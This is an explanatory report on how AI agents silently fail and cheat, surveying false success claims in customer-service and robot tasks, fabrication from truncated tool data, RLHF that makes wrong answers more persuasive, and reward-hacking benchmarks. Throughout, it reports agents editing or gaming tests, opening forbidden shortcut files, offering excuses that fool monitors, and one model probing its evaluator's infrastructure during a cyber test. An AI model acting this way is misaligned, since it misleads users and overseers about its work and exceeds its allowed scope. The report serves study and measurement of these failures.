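The first collection, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. An airline agent may say that it has refunded $686 to the customer's card when the database shows no refund. To catch this, a program ignores what the agent wrote and compares the final state of the database with the state the task required. Of 9,876 runs by eight families of models, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the closing message, using text patterns that agreed with a human reader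 on 91.5% of 200 sampled cases. The agent claimed to have finished in 616 failures (36% of failures and 6.2% of all runs), admitted that it had not in 753, and was unclear in the other 361. These false claims of success made up 13% of the failures of GPT-5.2 and 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, which tended to argue that an action must have worked instead of checking.

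In the second collection, AppWorld, agents handle a person's email, calendar, payments, music and shopping. At the end, an agent can write "success" or "fail" into a field of a supervisor's database, and separate tests check whether the apps' data changed as the task required. Because the agent records its verdict directly, the result doesn't depend on using text patterns to interpret closing messages. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded verdict.

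The 75.8% figure depends on which runs Advani counted. He left out two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" every time they finished, so their verdicts carried no information. Leaving them out lowers the share. He also left out 3,120 runs that stopped without a verdict, which probably raises it. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current agents do this. It does show that agents able to record a failure mostly didn't. In a typical false success, the agent repeatedly looked up liked songs or transactions, changed nothing, and reported that it was done. The share was highest for Spotify tasks (94.5%) and lowest for Amazon tasks (65.2%), which require orders and payments.

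Companies often have a second language model, an *LLM judge*, read the record of a run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five judges with five sets of instructions on 295 runs from tau2-bench. He measured how often a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen true one (the AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5). The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. With the message left in, the same judge scored 0.58. Giving it the full task specification, which the agent never had, did not improve the result (0.63).

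Confident language seems to mislead the judges. Runs that falsely claim success and runs that admit failure both leave the task undone, so a judge that looked at outcomes would rate them about equally. Instead, three judges rated confidently worded runs as less likely to have failed, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. A monitor of this kind therefore mostly catches agents that admit their failures.

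Advani also concludes that judges fail on AppWorld, where none scored above 0.54, but that evidence is weaker because the test set contained only false successes and honest failures. A perfect judge would have answered "not completed" in every case and had no reason to rate the two groups differently, so it would also have scored about 0.5.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better than the best judge on tau2-bench. When it flagged a tenth of the runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, against 13% for the judge, though half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. It also relied on vocabulary specific to each business, and lost much of its accuracy when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones.

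False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline runs and 47% in the retail runs, but only 3% in the telecom runs, where the simulated customer can check the state of things independently. Having a second party who can check may well discourage false claims, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because there was only one domain of this type, with 15 false successes.

When current models control robots, they also often claim to have completed tasks they failed. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 simulated manipulation tasks, such as inserting a graphics card or solving the Tower of Hanoi, to two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra. A separate program scored each episode from the logged motion, and the agents were not shown the scores. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex in 70.9%, which is about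 a quarter and a fifth of all their episodes, respectively.

The agents often already had evidence that they had failed. On 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues showed a fresh judge only the final camera frames that the agent had received, and it recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of completion and 80.9% of Codex's. The judge ran on the same underlying model as Codex. The agents had made most of these false claims without looking at the scene again. Checking individual actions helped only a little. When the robot's software reported failed grasps and placements, the share of failed episodes that ended in a completion claim fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, and the success rate stayed the same. A task can fail even if every grasp succeeds. In one real-robot run, Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking their spacing and declared the job complete.

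### Tools that return half the data

An agent may also report a wrong result because its tools returned incomplete data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. They deliberately planned one of nine tool faults for each run and compared the agents' answers with the known correct ones. Across 2,100 such runs, the agents answered correctly in 45.6%, failed honestly in 37.1%, and asserted a wrong or unsupported answer, which the paper calls fabrication, in 17.3%. These proportions varied greatly with the type of fault.

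| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible but truncated data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a read returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000. The right figure was $48,750, but nothing about the answer looked wrong.

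These faults affected different tools and tasks, so the table alone cannot show that the content of the response caused the difference. Kaynar and colleagues therefore broke the same call in the same way and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. For DeepSeek-V4, the rates for partial data and denial were 25% and 0%, but for the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, they were nearly the same (37% and 33%). The researchers also state that the type of fault matters more than the model. It does explain more of the variance in fabrication (6.1%, against 3.8% for the model), but most of the variance comes from other sources.

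Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism *silent ingestion*. In 554 of 609 runs with truncated or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once and otherwise worked with what it had received. "Fabrication" is a slightly misleading word for this, since an agent that correctly adds up the rows it has invents nothing. This may be why an instruction never to make up values reduced fabrication for most faults, but the rate was still 40% for truncated data. A supervising model had the same difficulty, intervening only after an error had appeared and not at all in 224 of 324 runs with truncated data.

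### Raters persuaded of wrong answers

If the judge is a person, training can select for answers that persuade people. Wen and colleagues tested in 2024 whether ordinary RLHF does this without anyone intending it, using two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a small language model (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters) chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Its rewards came from a reward model trained either on judgements of similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the second, a model of the same size wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests.

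They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the verdicts considerably.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs judged correct, before | After |
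|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the raters hadn't become lazy. The model trained to answer questions argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The model trained to write code produced tangled programs that passed the few tests a rater would think of. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

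Later work has cast serious doubt on what caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward model received no story at all, so it could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and the policy could not learn to answer correctly. When they reran the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

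Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, the full stories, a newer language model and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. With the new set-up and the shortened stories, the model learned little, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared. Missing text therefore cannot fully explain the original result. They tested only this one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. They accept that systems optimised on user feedback have misled people in practice. In the programming task, they found milder truncation and a tight limit on output length that may itself have encouraged dense code.

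*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the same critique, includes a reply from Wen's group. They said that shortened inputs are common in training software and that they had withheld the story on purpose, because a hurried human rater cannot check a long text either. The original paper did not mention this choice and presented its set-up as standard practice.

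People did approve more wrong answers after training, but this result no longer shows that ordinary RLHF has that effect. It supports the narrower claim that training seems to make errors harder to catch when the reward cannot distinguish a true answer from a plausible one.

### Raters who see only the log

A rater with unlimited time may still not see what the system did. ChatGPT's users, for instance, can rate an answer without seeing the web pages it drew on. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of this situation. Let G(s) be the true value of a full course of events s, O(s) the part that the rater observes, and B(s′ | o) the probability that the rater assigns to s′ after observing o. The rater's estimate is then an average over everything that might have happened:

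G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

where the sum runs over all s′. If raters compare these estimates when they choose between two runs, and what they see depends only on what happened, then even unlimited comparisons teach the reward model G_obs instead of G.

One of the paper's examples is an agent that installs graphics software and can send error messages where nobody reads them. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all installations work at once, which is worth 10 and leaves a clean log. The other half produce an error. The agent can then repair the fault, which is worth only 6 because of the lost time and leaves both the error and the repair in the log. Or it can suppress the message and stop, which leaves a clean log and a broken installation, worth −2.

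Suppose that before training the agent hides a third of its errors and repairs the rest. Clean logs then come from working installations (1/2 of all runs) and hidden failures (1/6 of all runs), so a quarter of clean logs come from failures. If the rater knows this, they value a clean log at ¾ × 10 + ¼ × (−2) = 7 and a log with a repair at 6, so hiding an error scores better than fixing it.

| What the agent does about errors | Average value by the rater's estimates | True average value |
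|---|---|---|
| Repairs all of them | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Hides a third, repairs the rest (before training) | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Hides all of them | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The estimates rank the three policies in reverse order, even though the rater is neither careless nor gullible. The reward model values a clean log at 7, which is correct for the agent that produced the comparisons. Training then changes the agent, but the reward model keeps the old value. Once the agent hides every error, half of the clean logs conceal a failure, and a clean log is worth only 4. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would not be fooled on average. But the only change visible in the logs is that errors have stopped appearing, which looks like progress.

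Lang and colleagues call this behaviour *deceptive inflation*, where a policy gains score by increasing the rater's overestimates. They also define *overjustification*, where a policy gives up true value to reduce the rater's underestimates. In the example, the rater values a working installation at 7 when it is worth 10. Adding a long proof of success might reduce the true value by 2, to 8, but raise the rater's estimate to 8. They prove that if observations are deterministic and training settles on a policy that is best by the rater's estimates but not truly best, that policy must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that the estimates rank lower.

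The proof assumes that raters follow the choice formula, but it does not require the agent to intend to deceive. The experiments are tiny simulations with an artificial rater, in which the agent switched between hiding errors and installing openly at the level of suspicion that the theory predicts. When Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs, it found the truly best policy in three of four test cases. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed messages, so comparisons reveal only the average value of the two outcomes, and collecting more comparisons would not help.

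### Harm that arrives late or goes unmeasured

Raters usually judge a system soon after it has finished, and the harm may come later. A customer who hears that a refund is on its way has no reason to complain until it fails to arrive, so any rating given at the end of the chat will count the conversation as a success. In Advani's description of false success, customers believe the problem is solved and orders stay open until the damage builds up. If an agent handled 1,000 requests a day with the 6.2% rate from tau2-bench, and customers noticed after 30 days, nearly 1,900 false successes would accumulate before the first complaint. The complaint might then go to a bank or a billing department instead of the people who can change the criterion. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) points out that in connected software, a suppressed error can also corrupt the data that other programs use, which makes the damage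 harder to trace.

Other harms fall on people who do not appear in the measurements. The patients whom the health-care tool passed over had low bills, which confirmed its forecasts. They could not see other people's scores, so they could not discover that a healthier person had received a place instead of them. Arrest records have a similar gap, because an offence that never leads to an arrest cannot count against a forecast of arrests. This explanation rests more on cases and reasoning than on experiments. Measuring it directly would require following up the people whom a system did not select.

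### Does training favour code that hides its errors?

Parris proposes that several of these mechanisms combine when language models write software, and calls this the *Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, raters punish a program that crashes more than one that finishes and returns something wrong. Training on their judgements would favour code that conceals failures. A typical case is a function that catches the error when saving data fails and returns "ok" anyway.

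Parris wrote a scanner to look for such code, with 15 checks, 13 of them automatic, and compared 955 files attributed to AI agents with 955 files by people, matched by programming language and size. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings and the human files 0.242, a ratio of 1.8. The AI files had more in JavaScript, Python and TypeScript. The difference was clearest for code that swallows errors, with 263 failed checks in the AI files and 185 in the human files. The human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks, with 96 failed checks to the AI files' 80. A smaller pilot had found a ratio of 1.3, with no real difference in Python.

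This is evidence that the two sets of files differ, but RLHF is only one possible cause. The AI files may come from different kinds of projects, since Parris did not match them by purpose. Models may have learned the habit from human code before RLHF, or users may have asked for programs that never crash. Parris also designed the checks around the hypothesis, and a flagged pattern is not always a defect, because some programs should carry on after an error. In a side experiment, a language model checked three files and, in two of them, passed every check that the scanner had failed. Without an independent verdict on those files, we cannot tell whether the scanner or the model was wrong.

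In the tool-fault experiment, agents honestly reported a denied permission in 78.1% of runs. That rate is higher than one would expect if training had taught models to conceal failure in general, which gives a small reason to doubt the hypothesis. However, the hypothesis is about the programs that models write, and these agents were answering questions.

Parris suggests comparing a base model with its RLHF-trained version on the same programming tasks. For a fair test, researchers should run the programs, make a disk or network connection fail on purpose, and record how often each program reports success anyway. They should repeat this at several stages of training, since the hypothesis predicts that concealment grows with optimisation pressure. Even then, something in the training other than the penalty for crashes could explain any difference between the models. A stronger experiment would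 train two copies of one model, one with raters who see only whether a program ran and one with raters who also see whether its report was true. If both copies concealed failures equally often, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

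## How can such failures be found, and how common are they?

To find a silent failure, people need a check that makes different errors from the checks already in use. They can judge a sample of outputs by a stricter standard, set tasks that a system can pass only by cheating, or read the record of what the system did. They can also examine the test itself. Published rates of cheating range from near zero to well over 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers measured cheating.

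### What a clean audit proves

The simplest method is to draw outputs at random and have someone judge them more carefully than the criterion does. Suppose an auditor examines 300 outputs and finds no failure. If a fraction p of all outputs fail, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5% at p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such samples. The auditor can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. (For n clean outputs, the bound is roughly 3/n.)

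This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor catches only a fraction q of them, a random output reveals a failure with probability qp, and the bound on p rises to about 3/(qn). An auditor who catches half the failures has shown only that at most about 2% of outputs fail. In the last row of the table, q is the share of false successes that the best LLM judge caught in Advani's customer-service runs when it flagged a tenth of the runs.

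| Share of failures the auditor catches | Upper bound after 300 clean outputs | Clean outputs needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 600 |
| 13% | 7.6% | 2,300 |

One can estimate q by adding known failures to the sample and measuring the fraction the auditor catches. But somebody has already caught these failures, so they are probably easier to catch than the rest, which would make the estimate too high. A larger sample doesn't help if the auditor can't recognise a certain kind of failure at all, which was the problem with checking the health-care tool against cost.

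Auditors also raise false alarms. If they flag a fraction r of the good outputs, the share of outputs they flag is f = qp + r(1 − p), and so

p = (f − r)/(q − r).

Suppose an auditor who catches half the failures flags 30 of 300 outputs. The estimated failure rate is 11% if the false-alarm rate is 5%, but under 5% if the false-alarm rate is 8%. When failures are rare, small errors in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot, so it is worth having people confirm each flag. The US standards agency NIST did this when it searched old records of agents' test runs for cheating. It warned that its search tool could still have missed cases, since confirming flags removes false alarms but doesn't find the failures that nobody flagged.

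Closer inspection can find many failures that a benchmark's tests miss. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes an automated review of models' solutions to GSO, a benchmark that measures how well models can make software run faster. The review classed 30% of the solutions as reward hacks. GSO's own correctness tests had caught many of these, but 18% of all solutions were hacks that passed the tests.

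*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several detectors on programming problems where agents could easily tamper with the tests: an LLM judge, a check for edited test files, and extra tests that the agents never saw. Each was verified against human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the extra tests added very little. Advani's poor results with LLM judges came from a different kind of task. A judge can find evidence of tampering in the program it reads, but it often cannot tell from a customer-service chat whether the refund went through.

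### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

An auditor has to judge whether each success is genuine. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of this work by using tasks that a model can pass only by violating the written instructions. To create them, a language model altered the tests in two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects), so that they contradicted the instructions. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value, so that a function that should return 4 must return 5 to pass. The "conflicting" version requires both answers at once.

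The researchers told agents to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. An agent that passes has therefore disobeyed. To check this, they ran the altered SWE-bench tests on the known correct repair and on an empty one, and discarded any task where either passed (8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones). They could not do this for LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions for it. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks in each version.

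GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that produced whatever results the tests required. Agents cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form. The researchers suggest that an agent may need to understand the software even to find a shortcut.

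These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the strictest wording reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, though OpenAI's o3 still cheated in 33% of cases. Wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate was 66% with looser instructions and 54% with strict ones. Letting agents end the task by asking for a human helped more, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but worsened performance on the original, solvable tasks.

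Because every pass is a known violation, the records can also be used to measure how many violations a monitor misses. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating. The models caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where agents sometimes gave plausible excuses. One agent passed an altered test by giving priority to an outdated setting and called this backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation. If auditors of ordinary software work did no better than these monitors did on SWE-bench, finding no violations in 300 outputs would give an upper bound of 1.5% to 2.4% on the violation rate.

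The models in that experiment date from 2025, but newer ones also fail on impossible tasks. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

### Planted shortcuts

One weakness of impossible tasks is that an agent given contradictory tests may conclude that they are broken and repair them, and may say so openly. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to ImpossibleBench in *CheatBench*, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, and try to make each task look solvable. The benchmark plants a shortcut in the agent's working environment and records whether the agent takes it.

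Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, includes a clue to the shortcut, and defines what counts as cheating. In one task, an agent in a geography tournament must work out from a photograph where it was taken. The photograph's metadata points to a file of coordinates, and the agent cheats if it reads the file, but not if it only notices the pointer. Other tasks involve proving open conjectures, designing proteins, writing fiction for a job interview, and playing chess or Go.

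The overall score averages ten categories with equal weight. In nine of them, the category score is the share of episodes (or, for software repairs, of tasks) in which the agent tried to cheat. The tenth, sycophancy, measures how far an agent's probability estimates shift towards the user's opinions or interests. Overall scores ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47%. Each agent's scores could also vary widely between categories. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to cheat in every knowledge-work episode but in only 2% of the board games, and even Claude Opus 5.5 tried to cheat in 62% of the mathematics episodes.

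Phan and colleagues define cheating strictly. In most categories, opening a forbidden file is enough, even if the agent reads only the first few lines, never uses them, and tells the user what it did. The scores therefore measure how often agents break a rule, not how often they present bad work as good.

The temptation is also unusually strong, because in at least five of the thirteen agent environments honest work can earn a good verdict only by luck. For example, the protein checker accepts only a colleague's planted sequences, and the checker in a jigsaw-counting task rejects the true number of pieces. In one protein episode, after the checker rejected seven of its designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that submitting a colleague's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at the colleague's file, but it opened the file in the next step. These tasks are as impossible as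 those in ImpossibleBench, but the agent cannot easily tell that they are impossible.

The effects of short reminders varied widely between agents. The reminder was either a request that the agent solve the problem itself and submit its own work, or the words "Don't cheat!"

| Agent | With "Don't cheat!" | With "own work" reminder | Original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.9% | 79.6% | 74.9% |
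| GPT-6 Astra | 2.8% | 4.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.1% | 16.3% | 46.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 17.0% | 22.0% | 36.7% |

A few words therefore made a larger difference for GPT-6 Astra than the gap between it and the most honest agent in the study. The *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands, can matter just as much. When Phan and colleagues replaced each provider's own harness with a general one, Muse Spark 1.3's rate excluding sycophancy rose from 41.6% to 96.6%, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed (51.7% and 49.2%).

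Agents cheated in 74.6% of the episodes in which they voiced suspicion of a trap, and in 62.3% of the others. This difference doesn't show that suspicion encourages cheating. An agent usually has to find the bait before it can suspect a trap, and agents that never find the bait have less opportunity to cheat.

Other benchmarks detect shortcuts by their results. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with data tables and plants a shortcut that works on the public data but fails on data held back for the final evaluation. A gap between an agent's scores on the two sets helps reveal that it relied on the shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with shortcuts closer to those in ordinary work, such as skipping a verification step.

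### Reading the record of a run

Evaluators can also look for cheating in tests they designed for another purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models carry out cyberattacks by having them find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network. Each task has rules about which systems the model may attack and how. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a language model read the full record of each run and flagged any action that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. Nobody had prompted the models being tested to cheat.

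The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often each of the five models did so: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If each rate is based on 475 independent runs, the 95% intervals are about 11–17% for GPT-5.4 and 5–10% for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 therefore probably tried to cheat more often than Claude Mythos Preview, but the order of models with neighbouring rates could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty is larger if many of the runs repeated the same tasks.

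AISI refined the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had identified by hand. It treats the rates as lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some attempts. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

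AISI also reviews the records by hand before it publishes a capability score, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated undetected in its published results. The reviewers look at actions as well as outcomes, which gives this assurance some weight. But it covers only cheating that they can recognise, and AISI expects detection to get harder as models become more capable.

AISI set up one evaluation incorrectly, which made it impossible for the model to find the hidden string. The model eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

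### Scoring each new model on the same scenarios

A single evaluation soon goes out of date, so some organisations publish scores they can update as new models appear. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that reward-hacking rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With one pass-or-fail run per scenario, the lowest possible rate above zero would be 4%, so the 0.8% must come from repeated runs or finer scoring.

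Three models appear in both this tracker and CheatBench, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheats far less than Gemini or Grok on both tests, which is good evidence of a real difference. The tests differ on how often each model cheats and on whether Gemini or Grok is worse. GPT-6 Astra scored 47% on CheatBench and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 0.8% on the tracker, but this does not show that OpenAI has solved the problem, because both the model and the test changed.

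According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it scores. There is no sign that this helped Nvidia, as the reports place its open models among the worst for reward hacking. A larger worry is that any public tracker's score becomes another criterion that developers can train for without making their models honest elsewhere.

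### Tests that reject correct work

All these methods are meant to find bad work that a criterion accepts, but a criterion can also reject good work. The best-known example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair problems that human reviewers had already screened for faults. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

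The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, because they required specific implementation details and so rejected many programs that worked. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, because they checked for behaviour that wasn't specified in the problem description. These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, since the auditors picked problems that a model had trouble with. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty.

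Its intended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, is no better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* puts the public part at 731 tasks, so roughly 220 of those would be broken. OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in blaming low scores on bad tests. Still, anyone can check a claim that a particular test contradicts the task's description.

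When a test rejects correct work, an agent that solves the problem properly fails, while another passes if it guesses or remembers the detail the test requires. The criterion then ranks worse behaviour above better behaviour. Agents trained on such a test learn to look for what it checks for, and they may reasonably come to treat the written instructions as unreliable.

SWE-bench Verified also accepts bad work. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes an agent, built by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, that scored 100% on it by making every test report a pass. Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances can also cancel out, which hides both from anyone who checks only the overall success rate. Suppose that 60 of 100 submissions are correct, and that the tests reject 12 of these and accept 12 of the 40 incorrect ones. The reported success rate is then 60%, which is correct, even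 though a fifth of the programs that passed do not work.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) distinguishes two conditions for a sound test of agents. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark claims to measure. A repair task whose solution is in the project's history fails this condition, because an agent can look the answer up. *Outcome validity* means that the benchmark reports success if and only if the agent completed the task, a condition that OpenAI's narrow tests fail.

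Zhu and colleagues studied popular agent benchmarks and turned the two conditions into a checklist, with a third part on how to report results. *Every Model Cheats* reports that applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a benchmark of cyberattack skills, reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33%. Such a checklist depends on someone thinking of the right questions, but it takes much less work than having six engineers read every problem.

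### Why the rates differ so much

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Source | What counts | Situation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing the altered tests | No honest solution can pass | 76% (GPT-5, one-off SWE-bench) |
| Phan and colleagues | Mostly attempts to use a forbidden shortcut | Planted shortcut, honest work often rejected | 11.2–77.9% |
| *Hungry hungry reward hackers* | A hack that passes the correctness tests | Making software faster | 18% of attempts |
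| AISI | A detected attempt to break the rules | Cyber tasks with an intended solution | 7.8–14.1% |
| Gray Swan | Reward hacking | 25 scenarios | 0.8–62.8% |

The rates differ partly because the studies count cheating differently. NIST reported only successful cheating that a person had confirmed. *Every Model Cheats*, which also studied cyber tasks, includes failed attempts and probing of the test infrastructure. It also flags a web search as cheating if the query names the challenge, even if the agent found no solution. Its method would give a higher rate than NIST's for the same runs.

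The strength of the temptation probably matters more. To cheat, an agent must find a shortcut and then take it, so the cheating rate is the product of two probabilities. CheatBench makes agents more likely to find a shortcut by planting clues, and more likely to take it by rejecting honest work. In a separate experiment, Phan and colleagues repeated a chess test by Dean Valentine in which the agent could secretly consult a chess program. The original instructions asked the agent to show that it could beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do. When they asked only for its "chess ability with other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to zero.

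How often a model cheats also depends on the tasks chosen. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of altered coding problems and 2.9% of another. Differences in tasks may also explain why researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. On CheatBench, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models and took a smaller share of the shortcuts they found. AISI saw no clear trend and thinks that the details of a model's training matter as well as its ability. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) also calls some of the evidence on capability mixed, but concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

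These figures don't measure how often AI systems cheat in ordinary use. Most everyday tasks have no answer key that the agent could find, and many are easy enough that an agent gains nothing by cheating. If an agent noticed a shortcut in 2% of its everyday tasks and took it half the time, it would cheat in 1% of them, even though a benchmark of planted shortcuts would record about 50%. Nobody has measured how often agents notice shortcuts in everyday tasks, which would require a random sample of real tasks and permission to read the records.

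The true rate of silent failure could also be higher than these tests suggest. Ordinary users write vaguer instructions than AISI does and rarely read the record of a run. Tests of cheating leave out honest mistakes, such as those agents made with truncated data. Agents in Advani's customer-service runs also falsely claimed success even though no one had planted a shortcut.

The scores are more useful for comparisons. If two agents face the same tasks with the same harness and instructions, a large difference in their scores probably reflects a difference in the agents. A developer can also compare a new version with the old one, or find out which instructions reduce cheating.

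### One model, three time horizons

Evaluators also have to decide how to treat the cheating they find, and their decision can greatly change the result. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In some cases the model extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers.

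| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose, for example, that an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Time horizons magnify such differences, because a time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses one half, and models cheat on some of the long tasks that determine that length.

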